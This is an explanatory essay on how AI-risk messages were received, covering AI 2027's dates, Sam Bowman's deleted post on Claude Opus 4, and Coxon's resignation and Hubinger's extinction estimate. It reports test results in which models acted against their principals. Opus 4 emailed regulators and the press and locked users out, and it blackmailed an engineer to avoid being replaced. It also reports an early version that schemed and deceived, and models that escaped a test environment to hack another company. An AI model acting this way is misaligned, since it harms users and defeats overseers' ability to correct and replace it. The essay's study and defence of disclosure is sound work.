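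Lifland told AXRP that people paid more attention to dates than the team had expected, partly because of the name. He still thought many readers had moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come soon. He said some fixed on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed to learn that it was not the team's median.

Kokotajlo explained on LessWrong that he had wanted to call the scenario "What 2027 Looks Like", after "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast he had published in 2021. Colleagues persuaded him that the title should be short and include the year. Looking back, he thought that only one of his three favourite titles, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than "AI 2027", and even that option came with a web address containing 2027.

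Other people in the same discussion defended having the year in the title. One thought that a vaguer title would have attracted less attention. Another pointed out that the scenario contains only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence is like, so Kokotajlo's alternative title would have led readers to expect more on that subject than the text contained.

The criticism of the title is fair, but the team could have addressed it without changing the title. Alexander had already explained the year well on his blog. If the team had put his explanation at the top of the scenario in April, beside each member's median, the newspapers would have had the right numbers to compare.

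The team's own headline in November 2026, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", was not much more careful. In the text below it, the team wrote "likely" and assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development, but the headline left out both qualifications. "After All" also suggested that the team was returning to an old prediction, which is how the papers had treated 2027 in January.

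### What a missed date can cost

The best-known warning against raising the alarm too early came before *AI 2027*. In the late spring of 2023, after Hinton's resignation and several open letters had put AI risk in the news, a member of an effective altruism forum worried that the publicity had been "too successful too soon". He thought that AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away. If so, he wrote, by 2028 the panic would seem a bit silly to the public, just when the danger was becoming acute, and politicians who had taken up the cause would be embarrassed. He advised researchers to say plainly that they did not know when such AI would come, and that it might well take more than a decade.

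Some readers replied that even if extinction-level AI was decades away, AI would keep doing impressive things and nobody would accuse the researchers of crying wolf. Another reader disagreed, expecting people enjoying useful and apparently harmless products to conclude that the pessimists had been wrong.

Yudkowsky made the complaint more sharply about *AI 2027* itself, saying on LessWrong that the title would bring short-term gains but damage credibility when 2027 came, and that more cooperative people would suffer for it. Kokotajlo answered that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected before the launch. Someone else doubted that the exact year mattered much, arguing that nobody would hold the title against the team if AI looked anything but normal by the end of 2027, and that calling the scenario "AI 2029" would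 not have helped if AI still looked normal.

So far the 2023 worry has come true only in part, though 2028, the year the forum member feared, has not yet come. The mockery did arrive in January 2026, a year before the date in the title. But Kokotajlo does not seem to have lost his audience in Washington because of it, since he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's blog. AI has hardly faded from view either. Within nine months of its release, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

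Dated forecasts can also earn a forecaster a reputation in a way that saying only that AI might become important at some point could not. Alexander wrote that "What 2026 Looks Like" read four years later like a slightly garbled history of what had happened, and OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he published it.

The case for revising in public depends on the same kind of checking. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. They could then use the gap to adjust their dates. If they had kept the revisions private to avoid embarrassment, people would have gone on quoting 2027 as their view after it had changed. In the April 2026 update, which moved the dates earlier, the team reminded readers that it had promised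 to revise "in both directions".

Frequent revision may also make outsiders doubt the dates. Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, then to the end of 2030, and by November 2026 his team was again talking about 2027. There were reasons for each change, but someone deciding on a law or a career should pay more attention to the width of the distribution than to the latest median.

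Other critics understood the forecasts and think they are wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, Naam argued that AI was handling much shorter tasks in real work than the original scenario or extensions of METR's graph implied, and that the gap was widening. He cited data from inside OpenAI and Google, praised the forecasters' honesty, and said they had done their best before such data existed. Zvi largely shared the team's alarm, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He advised people to prepare for superintelligence that year, but also to reject any plan that would fail if it came later.

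## Sam Bowman's deleted post of May 2025: a test result read as a product feature

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4, with a system card of about 120 pages. For the first time, the company included a broad assessment of a model's alignment, in which testers looked for hidden goals, deception and attempts to avoid shutdown. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, summarised the results in a long thread on X. In one post he wrote that the model would contact the press or regulators if it thought a user was doing something gravely immoral. Many readers concluded that Anthropic had designed its product to inform on users, and Bowman deleted the post.

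### The post, its replacement and the system card

In a thread that Zvi reproduced in *Claude 4 You*, Bowman began with the good news that the testers had found no sign of systematic deception. But people who tried hard enough could get the model to attempt blackmail or help with obviously harmful requests. Bowman then warned users to be careful about telling it to "be bold" or "take initiative" when it had tools that could act in the outside world.

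The next post, which VentureBeat timed at 12.43 p.m. Eastern, described what could happen if they did. Bowman then posted that he had seen this only in clear-cut cases of wrongdoing, but that it could misfire if the model got a false picture of its user.

The table compares the first version with its replacement and with the passage in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) that both were summarising.

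| | First post | Replacement | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user does | "something egregiously immoral", such as faking data in a drug trial | Something "egregiously evil", such as marketing a drug on faked data | "egregious wrongdoing" |
| Tool access | Mentions "command-line tools" only as the means the model will use | "unlimited access to tools" | The testers gave the model a command line |
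| Prompting | Nothing | An "unusual but not super exotic" style | Instructions such as "take initiative" or "act boldly" |
| Test setting | Nothing | Nothing | Scenarios the testers invented |
| What the model does | Contacts the press and regulators, tries to lock the user out, or all of these | Tries to use an email tool to whistleblow | "will frequently take very bold action", including lockouts and mass emails to the media and police |

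A command line is a text window for running programs on a computer. Claude can use one only if somebody gives it access, and most people who chat with it on a website have not. The first post gave the impression that the model came with these tools and was free to use them.

The missing prompt matters just as much. In the system card's example, the model worked as an assistant at a simulated drug company. It had standing instructions to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. A simulated user asked a simple, loosely related question. The model found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from regulators and emailed the US Food and Drug Administration, copying the news organisation ProPublica, before the user could intervene.

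The drug, the company and the fraud were all fictional. Bowman did not mention the test setting in either version of the post, but he did in the notice explaining the deletion. He wrote there that the behaviour was not a new feature and was "not possible in normal usage", because it appeared in tests with unusually free access to tools and "very unusual instructions".

That notice overcorrected slightly. Bowman had just called the prompting "not super exotic", and Anthropic had seen similar, somewhat less extreme actions with subtler prompts. The company had also advised customers to be cautious with such instructions, which would have been pointless if no customer could trigger the behaviour.

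Anthropic reported searching 414 test conversations, in which another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour, for drastic actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 cases for Opus 4, or 14 per cent, against 45 for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic warned that the absolute scores from such audits depended on a largely arbitrary choice of provocations. The figures are therefore of some use for comparing the models, but 14 per cent is not the chance that Claude will report a customer.

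### How much of the trouble lay in the wording

Bowman's wording is mostly to blame for the belief that this could happen to anybody. He wrote "you" and "will", as a company does when it describes a product. The one "if" in his sentence concerned the user's conduct, and readers who saw that condition had little reason to suspect that others were missing. Zvi, who defended him at length, still called supplying such a quotable line "terrible Twitter posting".

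Readers mistakenly believed that Anthropic had designed the behaviour because they saw the post out of context, not because it was misquoted. Bowman did not say in the post that the behaviour was designed, and in his previous post he had told people how to avoid setting it off.

A careful summary could mislead too. The forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote that Opus 4 "sometimes" tried to email regulators and the media when it discovered a simulated fraud, and he attached the passage from the system card. Zvi thought this was correct, but that people reading quickly would still think the behaviour was much more common and much easier to provoke than it was.

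### The reaction from users and other developers

VentureBeat called the behaviour a "ratting" mode and at first described it as a feature. It later corrected this near the top of the article, but a paragraph further down still refers to Anthropic's "stated policy and feature".

Some of the angriest replies came from people at other AI companies. A co-founder of Nous Research, which develops open models, asked why anyone would use a tool that might mistake a spicy mayonnaise recipe for something dangerous. Ben Hyak, a co-founder of the monitoring company Raindrop AI, called the behaviour "straight up illegal" and vowed never to give the model access to his computer. Casper Hansen, who works on language processing, wrote that such statements made you root a bit more for OpenAI. Austen Allred, a co-founder of the training company Gauntlet AI, asked whether the Anthropic team had lost their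 minds. His post got 1.1 million views.

Others wanted Bowman or Anthropic punished. Jeffrey Emanuel wrote that if he ran Anthropic he would fire Bowman immediately. A user named Daniel called for the company to be shut down. When Bowman explained himself, Daniel replied that he had "already freaked out" and could not process new information.

Someone who had read the full system card could still raise some of the objections. The worry about spicy mayonnaise was an exaggerated version of Bowman's own warning that the model could misfire. Jeffrey Ladish and Scott Alexander both understood the test result but disagreed about how an AI ought to behave. Ladish, who works at Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, thought that an AI should never report its users to the authorities on its own initiative, because states could come to use it to control people. Alexander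 asked in reply whether anyone wanted AI to replace human employees with workers who would never blow the whistle, however vile their orders.

Allred understood more than his post suggested. When a developer called Theo questioned him, he said he thought the behaviour was an unintended result of Anthropic's excessive focus on safety. He also expected that getting an OpenAI model to do the same would take a lot of work. Theo reproduced it in OpenAI's o4-mini in 15 minutes, and then in a model from xAI. According to Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*, the programmer Simon Willison gave various models evidence of fraud and an email tool, and concluded that "they pretty much all will" report it.

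### What the deletion achieved

After Bowman deleted the post, people could no longer share the first version directly from his account, and anyone who opened the thread saw the conditions about tools and prompting. VentureBeat added the replacement and Bowman's explanation to its article. Allred later deleted his own post, though possibly because of Theo's experiment.

The original wording survived in screenshots and articles. VentureBeat printed it in full, well above the replacement wording. Wccftech's *Anthropic faces backlash as Claude 4 Opus can autonomously alert authorities* reported that Bowman had deleted the post and thought people had misinterpreted him. But the headline presented the behaviour as something the product could simply do. Dubach's post opened with words from the first version, then explained that most of the outrage came from people who had misunderstood the conditions.

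The deletion also became news. A user called NIK announced as breaking news that an Anthropic researcher had "just deleted the tweet about dystopian Claude" and quoted the original. That post got 1.2 million views, slightly more than Allred's. To someone who had seen only NIK's post, the deletion looked like an attempt to hide a plan. VentureBeat described the rewording under a heading that said Bowman had changed his tune, although he had changed only his description of the finding. Six days after the launch, there was still enough interest for WIRED to publish an explanation, *Why Anthropic's New AI Model Sometimes Tries to Snitch* (Robison, 2025).

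### The blackmail test

Anthropic described a second alarming result in the same system card. Testers again had Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails implied that it would soon replace Opus 4 with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer kept it running. It did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Opus 4's values, and more often when they implied that the two systems' values differed.

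To elicit blackmail, the testers built a scenario in which Opus 4 could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers.

Anthropic also wrote that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit". This is consistent with the 84 per cent blackmail rate, which applies only to the test scenario. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one real use in a million resembled the test closely enough to set off blackmail at the same rate. The chance of blackmail in any one use would then be 0.84 × 0.000001, or less than one in a million. Nobody knows how often such situations occur, so customers cannot work out from the test result how likely blackmail is.

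Headline writers mostly dropped the condition. The most misleading headline was Entrepreneur's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025), which turned a rate from one scenario into a forecast about the reader, though the line below it mentioned the choice between blackmail and deactivation. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* sounds like a crime report. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* made the behaviour seem routine, although the article explained that the model had only two choices. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) was more accurate, since a test can show that a model is able to do something, but the article omitted that the testers had closed off the alternatives.

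Anthropic published a fuller account the next month, after testing 16 models from several developers. *Agentic misalignment* describes how the researchers shut off the alternatives to blackmail in a similar scenario. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that his likely successors agreed with him, and that the chief executive and board were out of reach. In this version, Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and GPT-4o in 15 per cent. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. It stated near the top that everything had happened in simulations, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had emphasised how the tests limited the models' choices.

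Some people who knew the set-up thought the result meant little. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, a press feature, argued that the scenario "bordered on theatrical". Matt Popovich went further and thought the result counted against those who warn about AI. He wrote that they had predicted systems would do such things unprompted, whereas the testers had goaded this one into it.

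That is a good reason not to expect blackmail in the office, but a weaker reason to ignore the test, because Anthropic never told any of the models to blackmail anyone. None of the models misbehaved in the versions where they faced no threat and no conflict over their goals. They were therefore reacting to pressure, and a more independent system could face real pressure.

In May 2026 Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude why* that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had avoided blackmail entirely in this test. It thought the original behaviour came mainly from the text the models first learned from, and that later training, mostly on ordinary chats, had not done enough to remove it. Siddell (2026) covered the story for GB News that month under the headline *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*, though the "human user" was a fictional executive.

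### Whether the backlash discourages disclosure

Several people warned that the anger would lead AI companies to keep quiet. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, complained that people were punishing Anthropic for releasing its full safety tests, and expected more labs to hide their results. David Manheim asked people to imagine that only one car company published how many people its cars killed or injured. That company would look uniquely dangerous, although it would have the best reason to make its cars safer.

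At least one customer behaved as Manheim feared. The customer wrote that OpenAI and every other developer might be doing the same thing, but that "I only KNOW about Anthropic, hence my decision to avoid them". By then Theo had shown that the behaviour was not unique to Claude, so the customer was leaving Anthropic for companies that had not warned him about it.

Yudkowsky, who rarely defends an AI lab, made the argument in the most detail. He wrote that people can be trained just like AIs, and that attacking a company for a voluntary warning trains it to stop giving them. He suggested criticising OpenAI instead, for failing either to find such behaviour or to report it, because that would train OpenAI to look harder. He also wanted governments to appoint inspectors who would publish results whether the companies liked it or not. He thought it fair to blame Anthropic for building a more powerful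 model, but not for disclosing what it had found.

There was also a case for alarm. Cate Hall noticed how many people now answered "of COURSE it does blackmail", though sceptics had long disputed that an AI would act against people to avoid shutdown. She worried that users would dismiss the matter as unimportant because Claude had not yet blackmailed them. A Lawfare article argued that the findings supported long-standing warnings about AI systems that pursue goals by any means that might work.

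These two arguments are compatible, because a person can be alarmed by a model's behaviour and still want its developer to report it. Ladish told people not to punish Bowman, but added that they could fairly argue Anthropic should not have released the model. The system card contained evidence for that argument. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had advised against deploying an early version, which schemed and deceived more than any other leading model the group had studied. Anthropic thought this was largely because the early version obeyed harmful instructions too readily, a fault the company later mostly fixed. One critic objected that Anthropic gave no sign of having asked Apollo to test the final version, a criticism the company could have met by publishing more.

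Gratitude for a company's openness also should not shield it from criticism. The LessWrong post *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* argued that people should encourage labs to report such results but not overpraise them for it.

The evidence on what labs published after the backlash is mixed. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (2025), the Fortune journalist Goldman thought other companies would probably become less forthcoming. But her examples came from before the backlash. Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late in March, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April. In December, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that AI companies were withholding key information. That fits Goldman's prediction, but nothing ties the decline to Bowman's post, and companies also have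 commercial reasons for secrecy.

Anthropic itself does not seem to have gone quiet. It published two follow-ups on blackmail, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited it with "continuous industry-leading transparency". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute also found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, and it gave Anthropic an overall grade of only C+. OpenAI disclosed alarming results too. In August 2026 it announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be its first with "critical" hacking abilities, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

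All of this evidence concerns results that companies chose to publish. If a lab cancelled a test or withheld a finding because of what happened to Bowman, outsiders would probably never know.

Bowman continued to publish about the same behaviour. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and both published their results on the same day in August (OpenAI, 2025). In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported that every model occasionally blew the whistle, Opus 4 slightly more often than the rest. This time they gave the conditions immediately after the claim. The models had done so only when they saw what looked like very clear evidence of extreme harm by a large organisation, and only when something in the test had suggested whistleblowing.

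The more careful wording did not produce calmer headlines. International Business Times' headline for *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* said the tests had revealed models that "Helped Plan Terror Attacks and Attempted Blackmail". The article explained that the companies had loosened the guardrails, but the headline did not.

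## Jacob Coxon's resignation thread and Evan Hubinger's reply, September 2026

Bowman's deleted post was about one model in one set of tests. In September 2026 two other Anthropic researchers wrote on X about the danger from AI in general and reached a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he had resigned because Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Some people misreported what the two men wrote, but many of their angriest critics had understood it.

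### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026), he gave his story to The Wall Street Journal in advance, and the paper published it 18 minutes before he posted his thread. Reporter.gr's Greek summary of the Journal's story, *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, says that Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. But he no longer believed that any company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together.

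He then posted a thread of seven tweets, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprinted. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people developing AI sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", although executives chose calmer words for the press. He thought many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but felt they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon hoped American labs would agree to slow down, and he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. In the last tweet he asked other lab researchers to call for different conditions.

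By the next day, Hubinger had replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate was ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. In a follow-up he wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, which then do the same.

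The two men wrote about different periods. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" covers about four years, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. Because Hubinger began by saying that Coxon was correct, a reader could easily think Hubinger's number applied to the shorter period.

### How many people saw the thread

The table's counts for Coxon's post come from Axios' *Scoop*, Forlini (2026) in Fortune, paddo, and Johnston (2026) in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*. The other two counts, from Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, are for earlier resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril.

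| Post | When counted | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | 9 September 2026 | Over 115 million |
| Coxon | 10 September 2026 | Over 150 million |
| Coxon | 13 September 2026 | 169 million |
| Coxon | 25 September 2026 | 173 million |
| Leike | By September 2026 | 6.1 million |
| Sharma | After 48 hours | About 1 million |

By the last of these counts, Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's, and most of Coxon's views came in the first two days. The figures cover only his first tweet, which mentions neither extinction nor a ban, so they don't measure how many people read the rest of the thread. The same account can also view a post several times, which Lichtenberg overlooked when he wrote that "over 100 million accounts on X" were telling people that the subject had become respectable. Many of those accounts may have belonged to people who thought Coxon was wrong.

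Coxon was less senior than Leike and said nothing new. Paddo thought Coxon's post spread because people still working at the labs confirmed it. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for extreme caution. Statements from his former colleagues were harder for readers to dismiss than one man's resignation.

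Lichtenberg put more weight on timing. Americans had turned against data centres that spring, and in a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey 77 per cent were worried about rising electricity prices. Opposition to data centres had barely begun when Leike resigned. The AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, pointed instead to events that had made AI look more powerful. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Lambert also mentioned OpenAI's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

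Timing is the more convincing explanation, though both could be true. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already signed an open letter in July asking the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. So public support from inside the labs was not new, although a named researcher giving odds of extinction was much more striking than a letter about pacing.

Chance may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg described what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people keep hearing a belief, find it more plausible as a result, and repeat it. A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

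Some critics thought the publicity was planned. According to paddo, three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Hindustan Times' profile of Coxon, *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, reported that he had decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, and that they quickly spread his statements. Lambert called this opportunistic coordination with the media and thought nobody involved had expected it to go so far. Arranging a newspaper story and asking friends to share a post are ordinary ways to get attention, and most people who do both get far fewer than 173 million views.

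### What changed in the retelling

The presenter of NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* called Coxon "a safety researcher", which made him sound like a specialist reporting on his own field. But Coxon had described his work at both labs as pretraining research, and Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) also said he had worked on training models.

Reports also differ on how long he had worked at Anthropic. Coxon told Axios that he had worked there for four months and left two months before he would have earned any equity in the company. Paddo repeated the four-month figure but also said, citing the Daily Caller, that he had joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. Coxon's own wording was unclear, since he had written that he spent "the last three years" doing research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", when nearly all of that time was at OpenAI.

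Many people called Coxon a whistleblower, including Axios in its headline. He rejected the word because he had revealed no company secrets and was only saying in public what researchers said in private. The distinction matters legally because the laws that protect departing staff mostly cover disclosures of particular facts to the authorities. It also affects what readers think he saw. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but worried that pressure would make it cut corners later. People who saw only "Neither company is acting responsibly" would probably have assumed that he had witnessed specific negligence.

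Hubinger's estimate changed in several small ways:

- In Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, the figure of more than 10 per cent comes from Coxon, and Hubinger merely agrees with it. Coxon gave no figure in his thread.
- Paddo's summary put the danger at more than 10 per cent "this decade", which shortens the period by about six years, although the article below quotes Hubinger correctly.
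- The headline in Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, drops "more than". Hubinger's figure was a minimum, so he could have meant 11 per cent or 40.
- The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* said that Anthropic was "not on a path" to finding a plan. Hubinger had said "not clearly on track", which leaves room for success.

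Maxwell's summary for SFist also added a condition that Hubinger had not stated, saying there was a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans "without proper safeguards". This made Hubinger sound less worried than he was, because his figure was an overall estimate that already allowed for the chance that developers would adopt good safeguards.

Hubinger's wording made it easy to mistake his estimate for a company forecast. In consecutive sentences, he used "we" when stating the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I personally" when giving the number. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stated that Anthropic had not officially assigned a probability to extinction. The Next Web made the same point but also called Hubinger "a serving executive", which gives the number more authority than a team leader's opinion deserves.

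Nobody seems to have published view counts for Hubinger's two posts, so there is no good way to compare the audiences for his estimate and his clarification. News reports give a rough idea. The BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) mentioned the low risk from existing models in its second sentence. Financial Express, Hindustan Times and SFist also included it. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and The Next Web left it out. The clarification was therefore reported more widely than most corrections, probably because Hubinger wrote it before many reporters had finished their stories.

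Parts of Coxon's thread also suffered from context collapse. He ended by asking lab researchers whether they wanted to start "a superintelligent RL run" (reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward) without understanding the system's mind. He was addressing a few thousand people who could refuse certain work, but nearly everyone who saw the thread had no such choice. Forlini complained in Fortune that Coxon failed to say what people should do about the danger. Coxon had proposed agreements between labs and perhaps a ban, but nothing an ordinary reader could do that week.

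### Newport's charge that Anthropic had made a threat

The day after Coxon resigned, the computer scientist Cal Newport responded with *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The headline misdescribes Hubinger's reply as a threat. Hubinger had described a disaster he feared and wanted to prevent, without stating any intention to harm people. Newport also wrote that the researchers had declared "no interest in stopping", but neither of the two posts he quoted contains such a statement.

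Newport's argument does not depend on the headline. He pointed out that employees of a private company were saying their product might kill everyone and that they did not know how to prevent it, yet the company was still building it. He thought the danger came from a narrow class of agents, those that have hacking tools, have had their safety limits removed, and run for days without supervision. He argued that companies would lose almost no revenue if they stopped developing them, because most customers have no use for them. He doubted that such agents could become superintelligent but expected them to do serious harm anyway.

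Hubinger answered part of this in his follow-up. He was worried about AI that improves itself, whereas Newport had guessed that he meant hacking agents. Giving up such agents would not remove the danger Hubinger meant, although an AI that does research on AI might also run for days with little supervision. Anthropic's answer to the moral charge is that if it stopped, less careful companies would take the lead. Coxon had described that reasoning in his thread and resigned because he no longer accepted it, so Newport's question is still a fair one for anyone who stayed.

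### Cantrill and Gold on giving a number at all

Bryan Cantrill, an engineer who builds computers, objected that experts were frightening people without evidence. He confessed that as a first-year student he and some friends had run into a crowded computer room and shouted that a virus was spreading. People pulled out cables and lost their work. When the students admitted it was a prank, some people refused to believe them. Cantrill concluded that the public has to trust experts, and that fear spreads faster than any evidence that follows. He wrote that a parent hearing Hubinger's estimate would conclude that a newborn had a greater than one in ten chance of dying before middle school.

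One reply is that Cantrill knew there was no virus, while Hubinger believes what he wrote. If many people at a company privately think its product could kill everyone, the public has good reason to want to know. Coxon had accused executives of hiding this.

Cantrill's second argument is harder to answer. He wrote that intelligence alone does not let a system act in the physical world, where people decide what machines may control. He added that Coxon had mentioned attacks on infrastructure and extinction-level bioweapons without explaining how either would lead to extinction. The BBC also noted that Hubinger did not say how AI would kill everyone. Other writers, including Kokotajlo's team in *AI 2027*, have described possible routes to extinction, but someone who gives such a number to the public should at least point to one of them.

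Jake Gold, a software engineer, made a narrower complaint in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He argued that the public hears a percentage from an expert as a measurement. Epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks when forecasting COVID, but nobody has observed an AI causing an extinction. Gold accepted that technical people can use subjective probabilities to compare and update their beliefs. He also thought researchers should warn the public about AI, but without giving a number.

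Without numbers, two researchers can both call the risk "serious" when one means 1 in 1,000 and the other means 1 in 2, and readers will think they agree. If they give numbers, readers can see the disagreement. Lambert, for example, could say clearly that he thought the chance of complete extinction was too low to be worth discussing, while taking AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously. The Next Web considered Hubinger's figure news because of who gave it, whether or not it was correct.

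Gold is right that nobody can test this number, since people still being alive in 2036 would hardly refute someone who put the chance of extinction at 11 per cent. The figure is good evidence of how worried Hubinger is but weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. The same is largely true of the survey answers behind the earlier claim about half of AI researchers. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* took roughly this position, calling the risk impossible to quantify but the researchers' fear sincere.

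Other critics objected to the attention these two researchers received. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticised journalists for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best. It quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who regretted "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". When Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight, the presenter replied only "Wow". According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, thought that Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon but had given a plausible first-hand account of dangerous thinking at the labs.

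Thomas Dekeyser, an academic who studies resistance to technology, told NPR that talk of extinction helps companies that need investment, because it makes AI seem immensely powerful. He wanted more attention to present harms, such as data centres' effect on water and electricity bills. Big Technology replied that the warnings would be a massive failure as marketing, since they had led politicians to call for pauses and could hurt both labs' plans to go public. It added that speaking out can help the researcher's career through podcast appearances and book deals, though this does not make the warning false.

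### The campaign against Coxon and AI safety groups

Some of the hostility was personal. Lambert complained that several factions were making Coxon a scapegoat by picking over his account's metadata and his private life. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) wrote that Coxon was "haunting the internet with his presence" and had been breathing the fumes of an "AI psychosis factory". Hamiel also criticized the prediction of extinction itself, calling it preposterous.

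Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, attacked the whole movement on Fox News. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) reported that he called it "a doomsday cult" and blamed effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often prioritize AI risk. He said its prophecies dated from the early 2000s and had no basis in technical reality. The idea is older than today's systems, but the researchers who worried in 2026 could also cite what AI models had done that summer.

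Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was behind such attacks. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts spreading the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary. Critics had long used versions of these attacks, but Johnston found that each became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

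He concluded that much of the campaign came from accounts linked to the White House, the AI industry and political groups working for it, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the industry-backed political group Leading the Future. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

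Johnston has a stake in the dispute because he runs The Midas Project, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, and was writing about attacks on people and groups close to his own. His search for accounts that promoted hostile arguments could show which critics were loudest, but not what share of the whole discussion they made up. Accounts with similar interests may also post about the same news on the same day without coordinating. Coxon's supporters had shared his thread within minutes too, and counting their posts in the same way would help to show whether his critics were unusually well organised.

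His list also mixes abuse, such as calling people a cult, with ordinary policy arguments, such as the claim that existing liability laws are enough. Townhall made a version of that claim, saying that laws against fraud and hacking already apply whether or not the offender used AI. One can reply that such laws mostly work after the harm is done, and that nobody could sue after human extinction. A researcher who treats the legal argument as part of a smear campaign will miss the chance to make that reply.

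### The argument about funding

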